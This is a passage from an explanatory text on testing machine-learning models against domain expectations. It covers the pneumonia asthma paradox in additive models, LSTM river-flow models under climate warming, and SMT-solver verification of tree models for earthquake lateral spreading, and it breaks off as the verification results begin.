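According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The paper gives no figures for this, and the two papers from the 1990s don't mention the asthma rule. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) says only that researchers "suspect" earlier care was the reason. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and testing it would require comparing the care that patients with and without asthma received.

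The pattern could do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5 per cent die in intensive care, where hospitals send all of them. An accurate model then predicts a risk of 5 per cent. The prediction also holds on held-out data, because the patients in those data received the same care. If a hospital starts treating everyone with a predicted risk below 6 per cent at home, its asthma patients no longer receive intensive care, and 20 per cent of them die.

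If the explanation is right, having asthma really did lower a patient's risk, by getting them into intensive care, so asthma isn't a spurious cue in quite the same way as daylight was in the heating example. The mistake was to use a model of deaths under existing care for a decision that depends on what would happen at home. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and Ambrosino and colleagues listed the same assumption as a limitation. It is probably false for patients with asthma, and inpatient records alone can't show how much higher their risk would be at home.

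Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would provide the missing data, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. Instead, they planned to use records that another study had collected from both settings, and to predict outcomes separately for each. They also suggested a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would get the model and others would not. Unlike a held-out test, such a trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

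### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1997 data with a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve for each predictor:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The log odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built each curve from many small decision trees, so it could take almost any shape. They then searched the remaining errors for pairs of predictors whose joint effect the separate curves had missed, and added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs to the model. A reader can view each pair's effect as a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer showed the highest risk in the youngest cancer patients.

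If about 10 per cent of patients die, the baseline is roughly −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 at age 86 and subtracts 0.27 below age 50, so a patient whose other terms cancel out has a risk of about 14 per cent at 86 and 8 per cent below 50. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another doesn't change the predictions, so analysts usually shift every curve to average zero. A value above zero then means a higher risk than average.

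Doctors can compare each curve directly with what they expect. Without the pairs, a partial dependence plot of the log odds would only repeat the same curves, shifted up or down.

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but on these data the researchers didn't have to give up any accuracy to get a model they could read.

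### Other implausible curves

The new model had also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original team hadn't noticed these last two patterns, though it had rightly worried that there were some it hadn't found. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these two groups of patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

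Other oddities came from the way hospitals recorded the data. The database used zero for both normal and unmeasured values, and 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. That pattern would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone.

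The age curve jumped at 67 and 86, then fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed people's insurance and activity around 67, that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, and that the fall after 100 was probably a fluke from having so few patients. These are guesses made after seeing the curve. To test the jump at 86, they proposed training the model on other samples to see whether the jump persists.

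A smooth, plausible curve can also hide a fault. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to intensive-care records. In a model built from trees, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of oxygen uptake equalled 332. That number was the average, and it had been filled in for patients with no measurement, most of whom were healthier. A model built from smooth curves couldn't represent the drop, and underestimated the risk for other patients with values near 332.

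### Editing the curves

An analyst can correct an additive model by deleting a curve or redrawing part of it. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, called GAM Changer, and used it with a doctor to edit the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, smoothed the jump in risk for patients in their late eighties, and raised the risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. The last edit lowered accuracy by only 0.0004. However, an analyst can't use accuracy on these records to judge whether the asthma edit was right, because the patients had all received the usual care. Wang and colleagues call that edit conservative, since asthma itself may well raise the risk.

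Edits can also reflect what people want from a model. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan repayment model that predicted a lower chance of repayment for applicants with very little debt. Five thought this made sense, perhaps because such people had little experience of borrowing, but two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt. The other warned that careless users could add any relationship they liked. Editing makes a model match its editor's views, so edits made for bad reasons can make the model worse.

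### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models designed to be readable, such as additive models. The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, and then explain it with a second, simpler model. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. Otherwise, some of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which.

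A model that closely approximates another can still mislead, because it may rely on different predictors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only information such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

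She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the predictors are meaningful quantities in a table. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and reading the models helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. The AUCs for the 1997 pneumonia data support her view. The gap in the second pneumonia dataset shows only that logistic regression did badly, not that readable models in general do, because none of the 11 models tested there was an additive model with flexible curves.

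Model size is a harder problem for her argument. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.78, but it had 3,956 predictors and more than 4,000 terms. The paper examines only the six largest terms for each of three patients. A pattern as dangerous as the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size. Defenders of explanations made after training also dispute how unreliable those explanations are.

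### When predictors are correlated

A readable curve describes the model exactly, but it can still misrepresent the world. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to records of defendants in Florida. One model showed almost no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect. A fitting method that favours a few strong predictors can shift the effect of race onto other predictors correlated with it, and someone reading the race curve would then see nothing wrong.

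Correlation between inputs also makes a model harder to edit. The heating model 140 − 2T − 5D is additive, and both of its curves are straight lines. If an engineer flattens the daylight curve at its average of 10 hours, the model becomes 90 − 2T. On a 20-degree day in the home town, it then predicts a demand of 50, but the true demand is 20. If the engineer instead drops daylight and refits the model, the result is the correct model A, because the temperature curve then accounts for the whole effect.

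Refitting the model without asthma could make things worse, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also predictors, and the new model could use them to lower the predicted risk of many of the same patients. Editing the asthma curve in place leaves the other curves unchanged, but any part of the treatment effect that those curves already contain stays in the model. Refitting is a good repair only when the remaining predictors include the right reason, not just further signs of the wrong one.

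Adding a predictor may work better than removing one. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that retraining the model with a suitable added predictor, one highly correlated with asthma, would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. The time each patient waited for treatment might be such a predictor, but only if some asthma patients waited longer than others.

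An implausible effect can also mean that the model is too simple. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of children in coastal Virginia, sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, appeared to protect children against worsening asthma in a generalized linear model. The protective effect disappeared in a model that included interactions. In that model, sulphur dioxide combined with nitrogen dioxide or higher temperatures raised the risk by more than their separate effects would predict, which the researchers think may explain the change. Just setting the effect of sulphur dioxide to zero would have removed the implausible result without revealing the interactions.

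## River-flow models in a warmer climate

Doctors could check the additive pneumonia model by reading its curves one at a time. The neural networks that now predict river flow have no such curves, so hydrologists use perturbation tests, in which they change the weather inputs and see whether the predicted flow changes as it should. These tests matter most for climate change, because water managers have to plan for conditions that no river record covers.

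### Predicting daily flow

A rainfall–runoff model predicts how much water a river carries each day from the weather over its watershed, the land that drains into it. The main inputs are precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration. Potential evapotranspiration, or evaporative demand, is the amount of water that would evaporate from the soil and plants if they never dried out. Over many years, most precipitation either evaporates or reaches the river:

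mean flow ≈ precipitation − evaporation

A modest error in evaporation can cause a large error in flow. If a watershed receives 900 millimetres of precipitation a year and 600 evaporate, 300 reach the river. A model that overestimates evaporation by 5 per cent would underestimate the flow by 30 millimetres, or 10 per cent.

Process-based models track the water stored as snow and in the soil, and use equations to calculate how it moves between these stores. Hydrologists adjust the parameters until the predicted flow matches the measured flow.

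A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that reads the weather one day at a time and updates a set of stored numbers called cell states. Each cell state follows the rule

c[t] = f[t] × c[t−1] + i[t] × g[t]

Here c[t−1] is yesterday's value, and g[t] is new information that the network calculates from today's inputs and its own previous output. The gates f[t] and i[t] lie between 0 and 1; f[t] controls how much of the old value stays, and i[t] controls how much of the new information enters. If f stays at 0.99, about 37 per cent of a value is left after 100 days, so a cell state can behave like a snowpack or a slowly draining soil. An ordinary LSTM doesn't have to behave like this, or to account for all the rain that falls.

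Hydrologists adopted LSTMs because they are accurate, especially on rivers where nobody has measured the flow. One network can learn from hundreds of watersheds at once because its inputs include fixed descriptions of each, such as slope and soil. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) cites a comparison around the Great Lakes in which an LSTM outperformed 12 process-based models.

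Their own study used 212 watersheds in the same region. They trained three neural networks on 141 of them, with data from 2000 to 2010, and kept the other 71 for testing. They measured accuracy with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation between predicted and measured flow with errors in the mean and the variability. A perfect prediction scores 1. On the 71 test watersheds, each network had a median score above 0.71. Three process-based models, which had to use parameters from a nearby watershed, had medians between 0.54 and 0.58.

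### An expectation about evaporation

Wi and Steinschneider then asked whether the networks would give plausible flows in a warmer climate. They raised every temperature in the records by 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. The warming should increase evaporation and so reduce mean flow. They used two formulas for evaporative demand to estimate how large the reduction should be.

The Hamon formula depends only on temperature and the length of the day:

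demand ∝ daylight hours × e(T) / (T + 273.2)

where e(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature T. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy budget, because evaporation needs energy:

demand ∝ net radiation × Δ(T) / (Δ(T) + γ)

Net radiation is the energy the surface absorbs from sunlight minus the heat it radiates away. Δ(T) is the rate at which e(T) increases with temperature, and γ is roughly constant at about 0.066 kilopascals per degree. In this formula, temperature mainly changes the share of the available energy that goes into evaporation.

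The Hamon formula is much more sensitive to warming than the Priestley–Taylor formula. If the temperature rises from 10 to 14 °C, e(T) rises from 1.23 to 1.60 kilopascals and the Hamon demand increases by 28 per cent. Δ(T) rises from 0.082 to 0.104, so with the same net radiation the Priestley–Taylor demand increases by only 10 per cent. In the Great Lakes watersheds, the two formulas gave almost the same average demand for the historical climate, but after 4 degrees of warming the Hamon demand was about 16 per cent higher than the Priestley–Taylor demand.

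Earlier studies found that formulas like Hamon's overestimate evaporative demand in a warmer climate. The formulas work well on historical data because warm seasons are also sunny, but greenhouse warming raises temperature much more consistently than it raises sunlight. Wi and Steinschneider therefore expected a sound model to lose less water with evaporative demand calculated from the energy budget than with demand calculated from temperature alone. A similar, large loss in both cases would count against a model. They trained every model twice, once with each version of the demand, so that each model could learn from the version it would later receive.

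All three process-based models behaved as expected. Their median loss of mean flow was 17 to 25 per cent when evaporative demand was calculated with the Hamon formula and 6 to 9 per cent with the Priestley–Taylor formula. The LSTM predicted a loss of 20 per cent with the Priestley–Taylor formula, and its losses across the watersheds were much the same with either formula, apparently because it used temperature as a stand-in for evaporative demand.

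The network could rely on temperature with hardly any loss of accuracy on the training data, because even the Priestley–Taylor demand had an average correlation of 0.83 with daily temperature. The LSTM used temperature in place of the energy that sunlight supplies, which is almost the reverse of model B's mistake in the heating example.

### A network trained on the whole country

The network may have been trained on too narrow a range of climates, all of them around the Great Lakes. To check this, Wi and Steinschneider used an LSTM that other researchers had trained on 531 watersheds across the United States, many of them far warmer. Its inputs don't include evaporative demand, but they do include temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure, which largely determine it. For 29 watersheds around the Great Lakes, this LSTM predicted a median loss of flow of about 25 per cent under 4 degrees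 of warming, even larger than the loss the regional network predicted.

Differences between watersheds may explain the network's prediction. In pairs with almost the same precipitation, a watershed 4 degrees warmer than the other had on average about 20 per cent less flow and 20 per cent more evaporative demand, but it also received 9 per cent more sunlight. Warming a single watershed by 4 degrees without adding sunlight raises its evaporative demand by only 9 to 14 per cent. The network seems to have predicted the flow of a warmer and sunnier place.

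The figures fit this explanation well, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result. Another perturbation test could check it. If the network's response to temperature includes part of the effect of sunlight, its predicted flow should fall too little when sunlight increases and temperature stays the same.

Training on more watersheds did help in other ways. Warming should bring the year's flow forward, because more winter precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts sooner. The national network predicted a shift closer to that of the process-based models than any of the regional networks did. Its predictions also remained stable when the researchers updated each watershed's fixed descriptions, such as average temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow, to match the warmer climate. After the same update, the regional networks predicted more flow than before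 at 15 to 40 per cent of watersheds.

But a model can't learn the separate effects of two inputs from more data of the same kind if the inputs vary together almost everywhere. In the national dataset, the median correlation between daily temperature and sunlight was 0.85. A river model would need data in which the two diverge, such as records from certain places or periods, to serve the same purpose as the northern day in the heating example. Wi and Steinschneider suggest also training on simulated flows from climate projections, in which the correlation may be weaker.

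### The earlier test of direction

In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider ran a simpler experiment on 15 watersheds in California. They raised temperatures by 1 to 4 degrees and tested only whether the share of precipitation that reaches the river fell, as it should. Three process-based models passed in every watershed. An LSTM trained on the same watersheds failed in 6 of the 15, where its predicted flow increased with warming.

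An ordinary accuracy test didn't reveal this problem, even when the researchers made it harder by retraining the network on the 15 coldest years and testing it on the 10 warmest. The network's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency averaged 0.79, compared with 0.86 in the original test, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The harder test may have missed the problem because even the warm years in the record had sunny summers and dark winters.

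The national LSTM failed the test of direction in only 27 of 531 watersheds, and 17 of those had some permanent snow or ice. Melting ice can temporarily increase a river's flow, so in some of these watersheds the expectation may have been wrong rather than the network. The national network looked mostly sound in these results, and its fault became clear only in the 2024 study, where it predicted the correct direction of change but the wrong size, much like model C in the heating example.

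The researchers also considered whether their expectation might be wrong in places without glaciers. By melting snow earlier, warming moves flow from summer to winter, when little water evaporates, so in principle it could increase the yearly total. They thought this unlikely because most observational studies link warming to lower flow. Some of the failures were also in places like southern California and Arizona, which have hardly any snow to melt.

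### The effect of a short warm spell

Adding 4 degrees to every day tests a model's long-term response. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, studied what happens over the days after a brief change in the weather. They extracted impulse response functions from an LSTM, which describe how an isolated change in one input affects the predicted flow afterwards. In its simplest form, such a response is

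response(t, k) = [Q′(t + k) − Q(t + k)] / δ

where Q is the flow the model predicts from the recorded weather, Q′ is the flow it predicts when one input is higher by δ on day t only, and k is the number of days since then. If a day that is 5 degrees warmer raises the predicted flow two days later from 3.0 to 3.1 millimetres, the response at k = 2 is 0.02 millimetres per degree.

The functions that Bayati and colleagues extracted can change over time, so they can account for a wet watershed responding differently from a dry one. They can also be nonlinear, so doubling the change in the weather may not double the response.

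The study applied the method to 672 North American watersheds where the LSTM predicted flow accurately. In a watershed fed by rain, a warm spell without rain should lower the flow slightly or leave it unchanged. The LSTM predicted an increase in over 70 per cent of such watersheds. The warm spell also made the watersheds respond faster.

Rain-fed watersheds can still get some snow, and a warm spell could raise the flow by melting it. Higher evaporative demand can only lower the flow, because it draws water out of the watershed. Yet *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, the journal article on the same work, reports that short rises in evaporative demand also increased the predicted flow in most rain-fed watersheds. In snow-fed watersheds, the network often used evaporative demand instead of temperature to predict melting. Both rise in spring, so either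 would have predicted melting in the training data.

Bayati and colleagues list several plausible causes. Inputs that follow the same seasonal cycle are hard to tell apart, and training tends to favour simple shortcuts. Some drivers of flow may be missing from the data. The network may also mix up different types of river, for example by learning from snow-fed rivers that warmth raises the flow and applying the same rule to rain-fed ones. The remedies they outline include changing how the network receives its inputs and taking the type of river into account during training.

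The two sets of experiments found errors in opposite directions. The Great Lakes network lost too much water when every day was warmer, while the network that Bayati and colleagues studied gained water after a short warm spell. These were different networks, and any network can respond differently to brief warmth and long-term warming. But it would be hard to correct such errors just by making a network less sensitive to temperature.

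### Objections to the tests

There are no river measurements from the climate of 2080, so all of these tests depend on the researchers' expectations. The process-based models are an imperfect substitute for measurements. Their predictions differed on whether low flows would rise or fall under warming, so there was no way to judge the networks' predictions of low flows.

The three process-based models agreed about mean flow, and recalibrating each of them ten times didn't change the result. But they aren't quite three independent pieces of evidence, because the designers of each model made evaporation depend on evaporative demand, so all three were bound to respond to a change of formula. The case against the LSTM rests on the physics of evaporation. The physics is good evidence that losses should be smaller under the energy-budget formula, but weaker evidence that they should be 6 to 9 per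 cent, since energy-budget formulas are themselves partly empirical.

A second objection is that the tests create unrealistic combinations of weather conditions. Wi and Steinschneider raised temperatures without changing sunlight, wind or, for the regional networks, humidity. They acknowledge that a network may predict badly in such conditions just because its training data included few examples of them. Real warming would change several of these inputs together, and the researchers recommend using climate model output in future tests to keep the combinations realistic.

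This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the networks are reliable. The national LSTM still predicted a 25 per cent loss of flow when the researchers adjusted vapour pressure to match the higher temperatures. Climate change will also weaken the historical link between temperature and sunlight, so a network that fails a test because this link has broken may well fail for the same reason when someone uses it to plan a reservoir.

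As Wi and Steinschneider note, Lees and colleagues found in 2022 that some LSTM cell states, which act as the networks' memory, correlate strongly with independent measures of soil moisture and snow, even though the networks were trained only to predict flow. This is decent evidence that the networks represent real stores of water, but much weaker evidence about what fills and empties those stores. In historical weather, a network that estimated soil drying from temperature would track measured soil moisture almost as well as one that used the energy budget.

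A network can also contain the right information without using it properly. In the California experiment, the researchers trained some LSTMs to predict evaporation and soil moisture as well as flow, taking the extra targets from a process-based model. The networks matched both extra targets almost perfectly, with Nash–Sutcliffe scores of at least 0.97, and predicted more evaporation under warming, but in some watersheds they still predicted more flow. Adding both targets increased the number of watersheds with this fault.

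Floods provide better evidence in the networks' favour. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, found that LSTMs predicted extreme events more accurately than process-based models, even when the largest events were missing from the training data. This test used measured flows, so it didn't depend on anyone's expectations. But large real storms arrive with the temperature, humidity and season that usually accompany them, so the networks' success in predicting their flows doesn't show that they can separate the effects of temperature and sunlight.

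### Building physics into the network

If a network doesn't learn the right relationships from data, its designers can try to build them in, for example by making it conserve water. In the mass-conserving LSTM that Wi and Steinschneider tested, the cell states represent amounts of water. All precipitation goes into them, and water can leave only as river flow or through a "trash cell", which stands for evaporation and other losses.

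Conserving water didn't solve the problem. The mass-conserving network was also fairly insensitive to the choice of formula for evaporative demand, and with the Priestley–Taylor formula it lost more water than the process-based models did. The network could still use temperature to set how much water went into the trash cell. On some days it discarded two to five times a satellite-based estimate of actual evaporation.

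The researchers therefore designed a version in which losses can't exceed evaporative demand:

flow = water released to the river + max(0, trash − demand)

If the network puts 5 millimetres in the trash cell on a day when the demand is 3, the other 2 millimetres go back to the river. This version lost considerably less water under the Priestley–Taylor demand than under the Hamon demand and closely followed the process-based models in both cases. It predicted historical flow about as well as the other two networks.

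Passing the warming test isn't strong evidence for this network, because the cap makes losses depend on demand by design. A comparison with the satellite-based evaporation estimates is more informative, since none of the models had trained on them. The capped network matched the estimates about as well as the best process-based models, whose median Kling–Gupta scores were 0.79 to 0.80. The network without the cap scored 0.53 to 0.57. However, the satellite-based estimates and the networks in this comparison both use the Priestley–Taylor formula, which may account for some of the agreement.

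A built-in rule can also make a model worse where the rule isn't true. Water can leave a watershed underground or through a city's pipes, and a model that caps evaporation then sends too much of that water to the river. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) reports a test of a similar constraint in 513 American watersheds. The model's skill score, for which 1 is perfect, fell below 0 in 45 of them and below −1 in 14 of those. The researchers couldn't find a clear cause for the worst failures, and they dropped the constraint for the rest of the study.

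Hybrid models, which combine a neural network with a process-based model, depend on the quality of the process-based part. In California, Wi and Steinschneider also gave an LSTM the evaporation from one of three process-based models as an extra input. With evaporation from the Sacramento model, which American flood forecasters use, the predicted share of precipitation reaching the river no longer rose in any of the 15 watersheds. With evaporation from either of the other two models, it rose in more watersheds than without the extra input. Accuracy on historical flow was the same in every case, so it could not be used to decide which hybrid to trust.

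Building physical structure into a model can improve its accuracy as well as its plausibility, depending on the river. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) compares a network organised around physical processes with a small LSTM. The LSTM did slightly better where flow depends mostly on recent rain, while the physical network did better in dry or snowy watersheds and those where older rainfall matters more. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) claims that a process-based model can match the accuracy of deep learning on three continents. If that holds up, hydrologists may not have to choose between an accurate model and one whose workings they can follow.

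### Testing models against physical laws

Most of these studies tested one or two expectations on a few models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, assembled 37 tests of whether a model conserves mass, energy and momentum, and applied them to 32 models. They first fitted two models to the same river record, one of which loses 15 per cent of its water. The sound model had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93. Both scores are well above 0.75, the threshold for "very good" in a common guideline.

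About half of the tests compare two or more runs of the same case, usually with one input changed between them. To make sure a pass is meaningful, the researchers required each test to pass models that obey the relevant law exactly and fail deliberately broken models. One broken model, for example, predicts the seasonal average whatever the weather, and another can't produce more than 25 millimetres of flow in a day.

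Among the models was a publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting. It predicts only flow, so the researchers could apply just 11 of the tests, and it failed 6. One failure came from giving hourly data to a network that treats every step as a day, which a careful user could avoid. The other five concern its response to the weather:

| Change to the weather | Required response | LSTM's response |
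|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 times as much rain in the largest storm | At least 10% of the extra rain reaches the river | 7% |
| No rain for two years | Flow keeps declining | Flow stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Air 3 °C warmer | Flow falls by at least 0.10 mm per extra mm of evaporative demand | 0.088 mm |
| Rain in place of snow | Total flow changes by no more than 5% of the rain | Falls by 8.4% |
| An extra 120 mm storm | Flow is never lower afterwards | Falls by up to 0.18 mm a day |

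In the first failure, the larger storms added 526 millimetres of rain to a watershed whose soil can hold only 320, but the network predicted that just 35 millimetres of the added rain would reach the river. A forecaster relying on this network could badly underestimate a record flood.

This LSTM responded too weakly to warming, whereas Wi and Steinschneider's responded too strongly. Hydrologists therefore need to test each network, rather than assume that LSTMs generally exaggerate the effect of warming and scale their projections down.

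Building one physical law into a network did not ensure that its predictions followed the others. Li and colleagues tested a mass-conserving network at five stages of its training. It accounted for its water to within 0.001 per cent at every stage, but failed between 2 and 6 other tests. At four stages it failed a test of whether a storm produces more flow on wet ground than on dry, and at one of those four the wet ground produced less. Longer training did not make the network more plausible, as it failed 2 tests after 27 passes through the training data and 6 after 2,707. A hybrid built around a process-based model passed the tests of warming and extreme rain but failed 6 others. When snow was changed to rain, the hybrid's predicted flow changed by an amount equal to 35 per cent of the rain.

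Process-based models did only slightly better, passing 76 per cent of the tests that applied to them, against 74 per cent for the seven networks and hybrids, although the two groups weren't given the same tests. Some process-based models evaporated more water than the atmosphere could take up. Of the 28 models given at least five tests, only three passed them all, and the researchers had included these three as references because they obey the laws exactly. Wi and Steinschneider had used one of them, the Sacramento model with its usual snow component, as a benchmark. The result supports their choice, though a model can obey every conservation law and still predict a particular river badly.

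The researchers acknowledge that the tests use an invented watershed with invented weather, so a network trained on real rivers may fail because the setting is unfamiliar. The LSTM also needed inputs that the tests don't supply, so the researchers estimated them or used averages. For the hybrid, one reasonable choice of a missing input changed the outcome of two tests. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with the characteristics of real watersheds.

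### Comparing the model with measured rivers

Another way around the problem of strange weather is to compare how the model and the real river respond to rain. In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) statistically estimates impulse responses to rainfall, which he calls dynamic fingerprints, once from the measured flow and once from the flow that an LSTM predicts for the same weather. These responses can vary with rainfall intensity and ground wetness, so a hydrologist can check, for example, whether heavy rain on wet soil reaches the modelled river as quickly as it reaches the real one.

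This method compares the model with the real river's behavior, so it does not depend on a process-based model or invented weather. It can also reveal errors that do not show up in a single accuracy score. For example, a network might respond too slowly to storms on dry ground and too quickly to storms on wet ground, but still have a good overall score.

But fingerprints from the historical record can't distinguish models that agree throughout that record, as heating models A and B did in their home town. An LSTM that uses temperature in place of sunlight could have nearly the right fingerprint as long as the two rise and fall together. A hydrologist could better separate the effects of temperature and sunlight by comparing the model with the river only during warm, cloudy spells and cold, clear ones, if the record contains enough of them.

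## Ground movement in earthquakes

Hydrologists can test a river model on only a limited number of weather records, so it may pass every test and still fail in untested weather. If a model consists of decision trees, however, engineers can check all possible inputs at once to see whether it behaves as expected. Kumar (2026) did this in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* for models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake.

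### Lateral spreading in Christchurch

Strong shaking raises the pressure of the water between the grains of loose, waterlogged soil, which can make the soil behave like a liquid. If the ground slopes or ends at an open edge such as a river bank, the weakened soil can slide sideways. Engineers call this lateral spreading, and it damages buried pipes and the foundations of buildings and bridges. In the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, four areas along the Avon River moved by 0.5 to 2 metres, according to *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models*. The distance the movement reached inland ranged from 100 to more than 600 metres.

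Durante and Rathje (2021), in *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading*, gathered more than 7,300 observations from this earthquake. Kumar used 7,291 of the sites and four predictors:

| Predictor | Range in the data | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.37–6.05 m | Falls as depth increases |
| Distance to the nearest river bank | 0–3.29 km | Falls as distance increases |
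| Slope | 0–10.92% | Rises with slope |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.33–0.57 g | Rises with acceleration |

Peak ground acceleration measures the strength of the shaking in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A site counts as having spread if satellite images show that it moved more than 0.3 metres. By this definition, 42 per cent of the sites spread.

Engineers already knew that models could get the effect of shaking backwards. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained a model on a similar dataset, with elevation as a fifth predictor. The model was right at 84 per cent of the test sites, but its Shapley values showed that very strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk.

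### Turning expectations into logical rules

"Stronger shaking makes spreading more likely" is too vague for a computer to check. Let f(w, d, s, p) be the log odds of spreading that a model predicts for groundwater depth w, distance d, slope s and peak ground acceleration p. The model predicts spreading when f is above 0, which means a probability above 50 per cent. The expectation then becomes:

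for all w, d, s and all p₁ ≤ p₂: f(w, d, s, p₁) ≤ f(w, d, s, p₂)

The rule has to hold for every combination of the other three predictors, not just on average. Kumar wrote four such rules:

| Rule | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Groundwater | Never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m |
| Shaking | Never lower the predicted risk when only the shaking increases |
| Distance | Never predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a river bank with shaking below 0.35 g |
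| Flat ground | Never predict spreading under the same conditions where the slope is also below 0.1% |

The 5-metre threshold is cautious, because earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible surface effects when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres. The distance and shaking thresholds are specific to Christchurch. Any model that obeys the distance rule also obeys the flat-ground rule, so Kumar included the flat-ground rule only to see whether a model that violates the distance rule still does so where spreading is least likely. The data contain little evidence about either rule, because only four training sites, none of which spread, meet the conditions of the distance rule, and only one of them meets those of the flat-ground rule.

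### How a solver looks for a counterexample

A decision tree compares one predictor at a time with a cut-off until it reaches a final number. Boosted trees add up the numbers from many trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The cut-offs divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the prediction is the same throughout each region. Kumar's main model had 100 trees with 2,380 final numbers in total.

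Kumar used an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The check has four steps:

1. Write each tree as a series of if–then statements, and add up the trees to get f.
2. Write down what would break the rule. For the groundwater rule, this is w > 5 and f > 0.
3. Limit each predictor to roughly the range found in the data.
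4. Ask the solver for values that meet all these conditions.

Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, which the engineer can check by running the original model on them. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the rule holds for every input in the range.

Kumar illustrates the search with two small trees. When groundwater is deeper than 2.5 metres, the first tree gives −0.1 if the shaking is below 0.42 g and 0.05 otherwise. The second gives 0.2 within 1 kilometre of a river bank and −0.3 further away. To test the groundwater rule, the solver considers only depths greater than 5 metres, so it can discard the branch for shallow groundwater without trying individual depths. The largest possible total is then 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. This is above 0, so a site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a river bank 0.5 kilometres away is a counterexample. If the second tree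 gave −0.1 near the river instead of 0.2, the largest total would be −0.05, and the solver would have proved the rule.

The shaking rule takes longer to check because it compares two predictions. For one model, the check took 480 seconds. Kumar found that the trees can be checked separately, because if no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. Checking the 100 trees this way took 0.6 seconds. If a tree fails this check, the rule may still hold, because a rise in another tree may outweigh the fall.

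Checking data points, even a great many, does not prove that a model always obeys a rule. Kumar tested the unconstrained boosted trees on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs and found no violation of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the river, on ground with a slope below 0.05 per cent, where the grid had no points.

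A strip 5 metres wide may not matter much to an engineer. On these figures, the model would have passed with a threshold of 2.51 kilometres. Its failure on the groundwater rule is more serious, because it broke that rule at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres.

### What the solver found

Kumar checked five models against all four rules. Two were boosted trees, and the other three were additive models with pairwise interactions, the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

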